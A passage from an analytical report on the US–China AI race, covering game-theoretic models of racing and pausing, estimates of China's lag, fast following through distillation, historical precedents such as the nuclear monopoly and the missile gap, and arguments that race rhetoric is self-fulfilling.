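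Rivals may also trust themselves more than each other. Grace, writing in Time in 2023, compares the AI race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person thinks sprinting might break the ice, but that Bob might sprint anyway, and less carefully. Suppose each side believes its own system has a 15 per cent chance of causing doom and its rival's has a 25 per cent chance. The average is still 20 per cent, but the confidence each side needs to pause rises from 44 to 71 per cent. Tan's saviour premium thus weakens restraint even among players who are free to wait.

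Racing may raise the risk of a catastrophe. Abraham and colleagues assume that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, but acknowledge that the game would change if a catastrophe were more likely when both did. In the numerical example, suppose that *p* is 11 per cent if one side builds and 15 per cent if both do. Joining a race is then less attractive, so the confidence needed to pause falls from 90 to 84 per cent. If a race pushes *p* above about 21 per cent, a side should pause even when it knows that its rival is building.

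The same effect can also undermine a truce, because a side that breaks one will be building alone and, with nobody close behind, can take more precautions. If those precautions cut its risk to 8 per cent, building alone is worth 0.2, and with a 15 per cent risk in a race the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Whether rivals are in a stag hunt therefore depends on the risk a lone builder would run as well as the risk in a race.

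One of Grace's models supports holding back even against a rival that puts everything into speed. In the model, uncontrolled AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and another 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future, and the rival is somewhat more likely than the player to misuse a victory. A player that puts everything into safety gives up any chance of winning, but it should do so anyway because half of its safety work carries over to the rival, and a fairly safe victory for the rival is better than an even chance of winning without precautions. The result depends heavily on this carry-over, because if the rival ignored the work, the player would have given up its chance of winning without making anyone safer.

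A lead can also undermine mutual restraint by giving the laggard a reason to race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state that pauses continues to develop AI but with complete safety, while a state that races gains speed and has a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Suppose a safe victory is worth 1, losing is worth 0, a catastrophe is worth −3 to each state, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. By the paper's formulas, two evenly matched states are then in a stag hunt, in which each does better by pausing if the other pauses. But if one state has a lead that would give it an 88 per cent chance of winning when both pause, the laggard does better by racing, which raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent and its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.15. Even when the laggard races, the leader does better by pausing (0.45 against 0.30).

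The paper calls this outcome subversion. Promises from the leader cannot prevent it, because the laggard already expects the leader to pause and races for that reason. The laggard would join the pause only if a catastrophe were more than about 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

### Restraint while a race is under way

Each side chooses once in these games, but Abraham and colleagues also analyse a version in which two countries choose again every round until AGI arrives. The threat of retaliation is weaker here than in most repeated games, because it disappears once AGI arrives. Restraint is most stable while AGI seems far off, provided that mutual caution leaves the countries better off in the meantime than mutual haste. As AGI gets closer, being first matters more relative to the benefits gained before it arrives.

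In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can adjust their speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, both firms face a shared risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk stays level or rises the further that firm is above the threshold. Before any disaster, a firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's, where *α* is larger than *β*.

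Two firms that are level at the threshold can avoid all risk by moving at speed *g*. Each gives up 1 − *g* of its speed, which lowers its profit growth by (1 − *g*)*α*, but its rival's slowdown raises it by (1 − *g*)*β*. Mutual pacing is therefore worthwhile if the hazard it avoids is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing doesn't get the offsetting gain, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*.

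The real hazard may rise during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh compare these two cutoffs with an effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would give a race starting at the threshold the same value to the firms as the real hazard does.

Suppose a year of racing adds 60 per cent to a firm's rate of profit growth, a year of racing by its rival subtracts 40 per cent, and safety advances at half the top speed. The cutoffs are then 10 and 30 per cent a year.

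| Effective hazard | What the firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| **Below 10% a year** | They race, and no equilibrium keeps them pacing for good |
| **10% to 30% a year** | They may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| **Above 30% a year** | Pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not |

The middle range resembles a stag hunt. In one of the paper's examples from that range, a firm with a slight lead slows to the speed of the safety threshold. If its rival catches up and then slows down too, both are safe from then on. If the rival never slows down, the leader ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start. That is a small loss to risk to test a rival's intentions, though a firm that knew its rival would never slow down would not accept it.

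In the pacing equilibrium, the leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. The follower races to close the gap. Sometimes the best distance is zero and the leader pauses at once. But if safety is too far behind, the leader never stops, because a pause would mean a long period of danger and lost growth while its rival gained on it. Firms that would have paced if they had started near the threshold may therefore never do so if they start too far above it.

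Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If safety advanced at three-quarters of the top speed, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 5 and 15 per cent. Longer time horizons also help, because patient firms give more weight to the higher hazards late in a race.

Two firms can hold each other to pacing by threatening that if either departs from the agreed path, both will race from then on. The threat is credible in the middle range because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Secrecy weakens the threat, because a firm that releases a system *L* years after developing it can build a lasting lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival responds.

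With the same numbers and a discount rate of 30 per cent, a hazard of 12 per cent a year supports pacing only if the lag is about six months or less. At a hazard of 20 per cent, the lag can be nearly three years. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, no amount of openness sustains pacing, and if it is above the upper one, pacing continues however long the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators track their internal systems.

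In the model, a hidden system brings its owner neither profit nor danger until release, so the model probably understates the problem of secrecy. An AI company can use an unreleased system to speed up its own research, which makes secret racing more tempting, and the system could do harm before anyone outside the company knew it existed.

Two other assumptions favour restraint. Safety improves at a known rate even if the firms spend nothing on it, so waiting always helps. And a firm that falls behind only earns less and can catch up later, so it can risk finding out whether its rival will slow down. A state that expected a short lead to become permanent domination could not take that risk. On the other hand, the firms in the model care only about their own profits, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted some of the harm to everyone else.

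### Lowering the trust that restraint requires

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, look for ways to change the payoffs and beliefs that these models take as given. They define cooperation as companies maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety while still competing on everything else, which is less demanding than a pause.

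They argue that a company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts its rivals to do the same, if mutual cooperation brings large gains, and if mutual defection would be very bad for everyone. It also helps if the company would lose little by cooperating alone (low exposure) and gain little by defecting alone (low advantage).

Low exposure and low advantage can differ greatly in how much they help. In the earlier case with an 11 per cent risk of doom, a side must be 90 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. Halving the harm from losing lowers that figure only to 87 per cent, while halving the winner's prize lowers it to 55 per cent, and doing both lowers it to 45 per cent. Near the threshold, the temptation to build alone almost outweighs the danger, so a cut in the prize has a large effect. An agreement to share the benefits of AI would reduce both the harm from losing and the prize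 for winning, as long as the losing side believed that the winner would honour it.

Like Armstrong and colleagues, Askell and colleagues expect more trouble when the front-runners are close. Subversion shows that a wide gap can be a problem too, if the laggard sees recklessness as its only chance.

Trust can also build on itself. When a company opens its work to scrutiny, its rivals have more reason to cooperate, which gives the company more reason to continue. Distrust grows in the same way, so Askell and colleagues see some value in forgiving an apparent breach, since it may have been a mistake. They admit that cooperation is less clear-cut in practice than in their model. Safety spending comes in degrees, a company may neglect it without meaning to, and rivals may disagree about whether anyone has broken an agreement. This makes it dangerous to threaten to race forever after any breach,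 because a misunderstanding could set off the race.

If AI advances very quickly, the contest also becomes more like a single game, with little time for companies to build trust.

Askell and colleagues cite several precedents, including the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the American nuclear industry inspects its own plants. Observers generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemical industry. One possible reason is that the nuclear programme has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government body that can monitor it and impose penalties.

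## The case for staying ahead, and what a lead is worth

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously doubt that the United States and China could ever trust each other enough to hold back. They conclude that it is safer for the United States to get well ahead and then use its lead to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case for this in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.

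### The argument for winning

Aschenbrenner argued that someone will build superintelligence whatever the United States does. He expected the Chinese government to make an all-out effort once it understood what was coming. In ten years China had added about as much electrical capacity as the United States had in total, so it could power enormous data centres. He also thought it could steal the algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories. If he is right, American restraint would change who owns the technology but would not stop it from being built.

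He also argues that it matters greatly who owns superintelligent AI. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 292 soldiers, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Superintelligent AI could do decades of military research in a few years, so he thinks a lead of a year or two could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. A dictator who got it first could police the population with machines that never disobey, which would leave little chance of a coup or a revolt.

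Aschenbrenner does not trust a treaty, because a country could break it and reach superintelligence before others could respond. A country that kept to the treaty while its rival did not would fare so badly that each side would have to be almost certain the other was complying.

The last premise is that a country can use its lead to improve safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months at a critical point, or move much of its computing power to alignment (making AI systems do what their makers intend), and still finish first, but a country two months ahead could not. Similarly, in the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, when capabilities are public, the leader takes more precautions as its lead grows.

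The argument assumes that the winner would control what it built. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to make every other kind of national strength irrelevant. Katzke and Futerman share Aschenbrenner's view that superintelligence would be decisive, but draw the opposite conclusion.

### Keeping a lead and spending it

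The American government has adopted the first half of this reasoning. Its 2025 AI plan is titled "Winning the Race". 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, President Trump's chief AI adviser at the time, said the country was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". In September 2026 Trump rejected calls to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026).

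The United States has pursued its lead less consistently than the slogans suggest. Trump was willing to sell China some of Nvidia's advanced chips, and as of September his administration had not sanctioned Chinese firms that copied American models. One reason for the hesitation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, is that China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need. But in November, Washington made it much harder for Chinese companies to rent Nvidia's best chips in other countries.

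The White House wants to keep the lead, whereas Amodei would use some of it to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it now helps to build its successors. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment. But he says democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, since Chinese projects would otherwise pass them. He therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible through chip controls, better security and a crackdown on copying. Kumari reports that he expects such measures to widen the gap over three to five years. Amodei would accept agreements with China if inspectors could verify them well, or if they were so limited that cheating would not bring a decisive military advantage.

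An American company that slows down alone cannot use the country's whole lead over China. In November Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to news reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company that stopped for six months would therefore probably lose its place to another American company before any Chinese one caught up. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts. His plan needs American companies to slow down together, and he says that some ways of doing this would require the government's help.

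Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks even the whole lead is too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause at once and try to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. This fallback is close to Amodei's main plan, and he and Amodei differ mostly over how long it takes to make superintelligence safe.

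A government that waits until it feels far enough ahead may also never give up any of its lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and many wanted to get further ahead first.

### Where a lead in AI comes from

The value of being first depends on how big the advantage is and how long it lasts. In data, the leader's head start is short. American and Chinese developers train their models largely on the same public internet. Their models' improvement increasingly comes from later stages of training, which use specialised exercises. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that these stages took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take 55 per cent by late 2026. But suppliers often sell the same exercises to other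 companies months later at a much lower price.

Experience also makes the next model easier to build. In the patent race that Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues modelled, a small head start in experience was enough to make a rival give up. AI developers learn from one another too easily for a small lead to have that effect. A successful product, for example, shows other developers which ideas are worth pursuing. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a source familiar with the Chinese developer DeepSeek said the company would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

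High switching costs would protect a leader by making it hard for customers to leave. AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside* puts these costs at zero for near-identical models and reports that, by July 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese. OpenRouter gives programmers access to many models through a single service, so its customers can switch unusually easily. A bank that has tested one supplier's system and trained its staff on it has more to lose by switching. Still, rankings change quickly. The Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) notes that the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September.

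AI-assisted research can make a lead grow. Suppose two countries each advance by one unit a month, and the second is seven months behind. When a country reaches a certain level, its AI doubles the speed of its research. The leader advances 14 units in the seven months before its rival reaches that level, so the gap doubles from 7 units to 14. The follower is still seven months behind, because it can now cover those 14 units in seven months. But if each unit brings new weapons, a seven-month gap is much more dangerous than it was, which is why Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive.

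Fast following works against all of these advantages. Its best-known form in AI is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model. Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its systems in five months. It has since cut the amount they can collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but expects them to find ways around its defences.

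Copying helps a follower catch up more than overtake. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told his AI researchers to stop distilling other companies' models, partly because he thought distillation would let them catch up with the leader but rarely pass it.

### How far behind China is

Estimates of the gap usually measure how long ago an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. A commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was released on 23 October 2026 and scored 162 on an index that combines many tests. An American model had first passed that score on 23 April, six months earlier. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, puts the average gap at 7 months, with a range from 4 to 14.

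Other estimates are lower. NDTV reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the best openly downloadable Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap has narrowed to two or three months. All these figures are backward-looking. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the time China needs to reach today's best model is a separate quantity that depends on how fast China advances from now on.

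In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that China is about 6 to 7 months behind the United States in AI and would be 13 to 14 months behind without fast following. The shorter figure follows Epoch AI's estimate. The longer one relies on work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, judging by how models have improved with computing power in the past. Using evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiment, the think tank estimated that copying recovers about 6.5 months of this lead.

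ChinaTalk suspects that fast following is worth more than that, because followers also buy cheaper training exercises, pick up research ideas and sometimes steal secrets. It also thinks the true American lead is about two months longer than release dates suggest, since American companies often hold back their best models for months.

The 13-month figure is the weakest part of the estimate. Chinese developers could be closer than their computing power predicts, even without copying, if they used their chips more efficiently. ChinaTalk replies that developers with more chips can run more experiments and so should find more efficient methods, and that Chinese discoveries spread to American companies too. Efficiency is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but it could explain some of it.

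### What a six-month pause would cost

A pause shrinks the leader's lead by less if part of the follower's progress depends on the leader. Suppose the United States is 6.5 months ahead. Without fast following, China's own work keeps it 6.5 months behind. With fast following, China's own work would leave it 13 months behind, but copying the best American model it can see halves that gap.

| American lead in months | Before | After a six-month halt in development | After a six-month delay in releases |
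|---|---|---|---|
| **No fast following** | 6.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| **Fast following closes half the distance** | 6.5 | 3.5 | 9.5 |

If American development stops for six months, China's own work cuts its lag from 13 months to 7, and copying halves that to 3.5. Without the pause, copying would have left China 6.5 months behind, so the pause shortens the American lead by three months. If China couldn't copy, the pause would shorten it by six.

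If American companies keep developing but release each model six months later, China can copy only models that are already six months old. China then ends up halfway between 13 and 6 months behind, so the true lead grows to 9.5 months. The best American model on sale, however, would be only 3.5 months ahead of the Chinese one. A delay in releases could therefore strengthen the country's position while its companies lose business. ChinaTalk also expects such delays to preserve the true lead and perhaps widen it. It expects limits on computing power or on automated research to use up some of the lead, but not all of it.

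The assumption that copying always closes half the distance favors the case for a pause. With six months to study the same American models, Chinese developers might copy nearly everything in them, and the lead could almost vanish. To pass the United States, though, they would have to rely on their own work, because there would be no better American models to copy. On these numbers, they would pass it only if the halt lasted more than 13 months, compared with 6.5 months without fast following.

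Fast following also weakens the premise that someone else will build the technology anyway. If China gets half of its position from copying, it might still reach superintelligence without American work to copy, but it would take longer, and every American advance speeds up its progress.

### Nine times the computing power

Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that a few months' lead in AI models is not the main American advantage. He estimates that the United States has nine times as much computing power for AI as China. The pacing he considers would slow AI research, for example by capping the computing power used for it, but would not slow the sale or use of AI.

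A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so Parrack estimates that the American laboratory would work about 1.9 times as fast if both sides' models were equally good. It could then match its rival's speed with 29 per cent of its own computing power. With 57 per cent, it would be using twice as much computing power as its rival and working about 1.4 times as fast, leaving the rest for safety, security and customers.

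Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run far more copies of them. If the United States had nine units of computing power to China's one, and each country's laboratories used half a unit for research, the United States would have 8.5 units left for running AI in businesses and the armed forces, 17 times China's 0.5. Parrack adds that pacing might not slow companies much. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a slower pace might have prevented some of these delays. It would also give companies time to protect their models from theft, which could erase a lead overnight.

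One of Parrack's three objections to his own argument is that China might pool its computing power while American companies could not. If three equal Chinese laboratories combined, the American laboratory's advantage would drop from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times, and its extra speed would nearly disappear.

Export controls might also fail while the United States was going slowly. According to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, remote access to chips abroad provides nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggling another fifth. The existing controls have therefore had large gaps, but China could lose more than two-fifths of its computing power if the new rules close them.

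Parrack also worries that the United States could lose its lead by accident. Published scores are a poor safeguard, because Chinese companies may also have stronger unreleased models. A government that wanted to stop using up its lead before it was gone would have to leave a margin for error. If the true gap could be anywhere in Epoch AI's range of 4 to 14 months, the government could safely count on only four months.

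Parrack's figures also cast some doubt on ChinaTalk's. If 16 times the computing power is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. At that rate, nine times as much is worth about 10 months, and 3.5 times as much only about 6. The 3.5-fold figure may be the right one to use, because a single laboratory trains each model. If so, the difference in computing power would explain nearly all of the observed gap without any copying, and a six-month pause would use up almost the whole lead.

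### The American nuclear monopoly

Whether a lead of any length brings power is a separate question. Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes him as defining this as an advantage large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". The nearest historical test is the period when only the United States had the atomic bomb, from its first detonation in July 1945 to the Soviet Union's in August 1949.

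The American monopoly on nuclear weapons did not let the United States dictate terms to the Soviet Union. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet support in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States responded to the blockade mainly by flying in supplies. The bomb may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but nobody can show that Stalin would otherwise have ordered one.

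Soviet spies helped end the American nuclear monopoly by obtaining the US plutonium bomb design, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied. The United States also overestimated how long its monopoly would last, since American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely year for a Soviet bomb.

Aschenbrenner cites nuclear weapons as a precedent for a leader imposing safety rules on everyone else, in this case by offering help with peaceful nuclear power in return for a promise not to build bombs. But the main agreement of this kind, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, dates from 1968, 19 years after the American monopoly ended, and the Soviet Union backed it too. The United States had put forward an earlier plan while it alone had the bomb, but that plan failed.

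The American nuclear monopoly is only one case, and an AI monopoly might be worth more. The United States had only 13 bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later, far too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union, and could deliver them only by slow bombers. The superintelligence Aschenbrenner describes would design new weapons and the factories to make them, and could perhaps disarm an enemy before the enemy could strike back. Asia Society objects that there is no point in AI development at which one country becomes all-powerful, and that competitors will copy each advance.

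### Inventing a technology and spreading it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a broader reason to doubt the value of being first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which are useful in almost every industry. He argues that countries gain power from them mainly by spreading them through the whole economy, which takes decades, and that this depends more on having many ordinary engineers than on having the best inventors.

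In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across more of its industry and trained more mechanical engineers to use them. The United States became the leading economy. In the 1980s, many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them because it led in consumer electronics and parts of the chip industry. Japan then fell behind in using computers across its economy. On Ding's account, the adoption race matters more than the development race, and a seven-month lead in development is very small compared with the time adoption takes.

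The same delay affects armies. Electricity changed warfare in many ways, but slowly, and it gave the most help to armies that could draw on a strong electrical industry. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a lead of a few months in AI is effectively meaningless in military terms because armed forces need years to absorb a new technology.

China's policy fits this view. Chan testified to Congress in April 2026 about its "AI Plus" programme, which aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes the strategy as accepting models one or two years behind America's and trying to win by putting them into robots, drones and factories sooner. Lower prices help this strategy, and Kumari cites data showing that Chinese models could handle about 75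 per cent of the engineering tasks on one platform at about a fifth of the cost of American ones.

But Ding's argument does not automatically favour China, which he has described as better at producing new technologies than at spreading them. A country also needs chips to run AI widely, as well as to develop it, and in Parrack's comparison the United States has far more of them than China.

Ding's cases all involve technologies that people had to learn to use, and much of the delay in adopting them came from training engineers and rebuilding factories around new machines. AI that could do the engineering itself might remove much of that delay. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on this faster adoption, because a lead of months can bring lasting power only if the leader can turn new capabilities into weapons and production before its rival catches up.

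## The case that the race is overstated and that talk of it feeds it

The argument for staying ahead assumes that China is racing too. Some scholars doubt this, at least for AGI, and fear that constant talk of a race could start one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated the rhetoric of a race as a separate danger from an actual race. The rhetoric can do damage even if nobody is racing. According to *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which draws on their work, people who think they are in a race may treat ethical concerns as impediments and AI research as a fierce competition instead of a shared project.

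Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the talk of a race had some basis. Companies were already competing for a small pool of talented researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they looked for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI, ones that would encourage people to work together.

### Military AI and the meaning of "arms race"

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that competition in military AI does not meet the usual definition of an arms race. He uses a definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, in which rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Normal growth is 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while arms-race growth exceeds 10 per cent. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research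 in 2020 at $5 billion, or about 0.7 per cent of its budget. That spending would have had to grow fifteenfold in a year to raise the whole budget by 10 per cent.

This test would miss a contest over any weapon that is cheap compared with ships and aircraft. The Pentagon's AI funding requests rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That is about 31 per cent growth a year, from a very small base. Scharre's other, stronger objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, so countries compete mainly over how well they use it. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he called this an "adoption competition", which is close to what this report means by an adoption race.

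Scharre still thinks the competition is dangerous. Armed forces that automate to react faster make their rivals less secure, and the rivals may then automate too, until events move too fast for anyone to control. He also worries that armies will use systems before testing them properly. According to a CNAS summary (2019) of one of his earlier articles, the perception of a race endangers each country more than falling behind does. He therefore advises governments not to claim that there is an AI arms race.

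### What the winner would get

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. People who expect this tend to imagine a threshold beyond which one country's AI defeats anything weaker. But progress may be more gradual. A country whose AI had reached level 30 on some scale might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

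The leader would then need a very large lead, and its rivals could prevent that by stealing its models. Most observers put AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a scale where level 5 can keep out the most capable state spies. Rivals could also sabotage or bomb data centres. AI that rapidly improved itself might still produce a huge lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks people who want to race what they would do after winning by a year or two. If the winner stood by, its rival would catch up.

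Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their case by changing the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma in two steps. They warn that only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| Payoff to A | As supporters of racing see it | After counting the dangers of a race | After also lowering the value of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither races** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Only A races** | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| **Only B races** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
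| **Both race** | 2 | 1 | 1 |

They conclude from the last column that A no longer does better by racing in every case. But A never does worse by racing either. It does equally well by racing or holding back if B holds back, and gains 1 by racing if B races, so it should race unless it is certain that B will not. Their argument is stronger than the table makes it look, because losing should also be less terrible if the winner cannot dominate the loser. If A got 1 instead of 0 for holding back alone, it would gain nothing by racing, whatever B did.

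They also think that A's choice affects B's. Suppose B has a 30 per cent chance of racing if A holds back. With the payoffs in the last column, A's expected payoff from holding back is 2.1. If A races and B's chance of racing stays at 30 per cent, A's expected payoff is 2.4, so A should race. But if A's decision to race raises that chance to 60 per cent, A's expected payoff is only 1.8. Holding back is better whenever racing would raise B's chance of racing above 45 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

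### How a false belief can come true

A mistaken belief can start a race between two sides that would otherwise both have held back. In the first stag hunt table, mutual restraint brings each side 4 and mutual racing brings each 2, and a side should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so.

At first A puts that chance at 80 per cent, so it plans to hold back. Then a faulty intelligence report lowers A's estimate to 40 per cent, and A starts racing. B had intended to hold back, but it now gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing, so it races too. A sees B racing and concludes that the report was right. Both sides end up with 2 instead of 4, and A cannot discover the mistake from anything it observes afterwards.

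A report that B is racing pushes A to race only if B's racing gives A more reason to race, a condition called strategic complementarity. In a prisoner's dilemma where A gains equally from racing whatever B does, the report changes nothing, because A would race anyway. In a game of chicken, it might even persuade A to stay out. People who say that race talk is self-fulfilling therefore assume that the rivals would be willing to hold back if they trusted each other.

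### The missile gap

The best-known example is the American fear of a "missile gap" in the late 1950s. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the SS-6, a missile that could reach the United States, and several weeks later it launched Sputnik on the same type of rocket. In February 1960 American intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 35 such missiles on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 by mid-1961. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election, which he narrowly won.

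The projections were far too high. A later estimate in U.S. State Department records put the entire SS-6 deployment at four launchers, all at one site. Weapons and Warfare quotes the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, as admitting years later that the missile had been "only a symbolic counterthreat".

In a revised *National Intelligence Estimate* from 1960, American analysts wrote that they had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviet Union was making missiles and could not positively identify any operational launch site. According to Military Wiki, the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, looked through satellite photographs himself in January 1961 and found none of the large Soviet launchers. In February he said there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build the missiles.

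The United States went on building anyway and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In a 1967 speech, McNamara said the country had been guarding against a possible Soviet build-up and would have needed fewer weapons if it had had better information. By then the Soviet build-up had come. American intelligence had expected 205 to 235 Soviet launchers by the middle of 1964, and there were more than 1,000 by the end of the decade. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the false gap helped set patterns in the arms race that lasted throughout the Cold War.

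The false belief explains only part of this. The largest American expansion came after the photographs had shown there was no gap, so uncertainty about Soviet plans and pressure at home must have mattered too. The Soviet Union also had its own reasons to build more missiles, especially after it had to back down over Cuba in 1962. According to a 1968 paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, the intelligence estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it.

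A similar mistake about AI could last longer, because satellites can photograph launchers and data centres but cannot show what a model can do or what its owners plan to build next.

### Who says there is a race

False alarms about a rival can benefit people at home. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares the AI lobby to earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats, had privileged information and stood to gain from competitive policies. Transformer gives several examples. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. OpenAI's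 2025 submission on the government's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) blames arms-race language for weakening American AI regulation.

A company can profit from a true warning, so these examples do not settle what China is doing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to that question in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, he points out that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. He argues that the story of the United States and China competing for global dominance through AI began as a fiction and in important ways still is one. He thinks the race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies.

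Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article and, with Cave, the 2018 paper. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on him for their account of China. Together, these works are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies would be.

### What China is trying to do

China's official plans mostly support him. The AI Plus programme, which aims to spread AI through the economy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The country's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI is closer in meaning to "general-purpose AI", which suggests wide use more than a single breakthrough.

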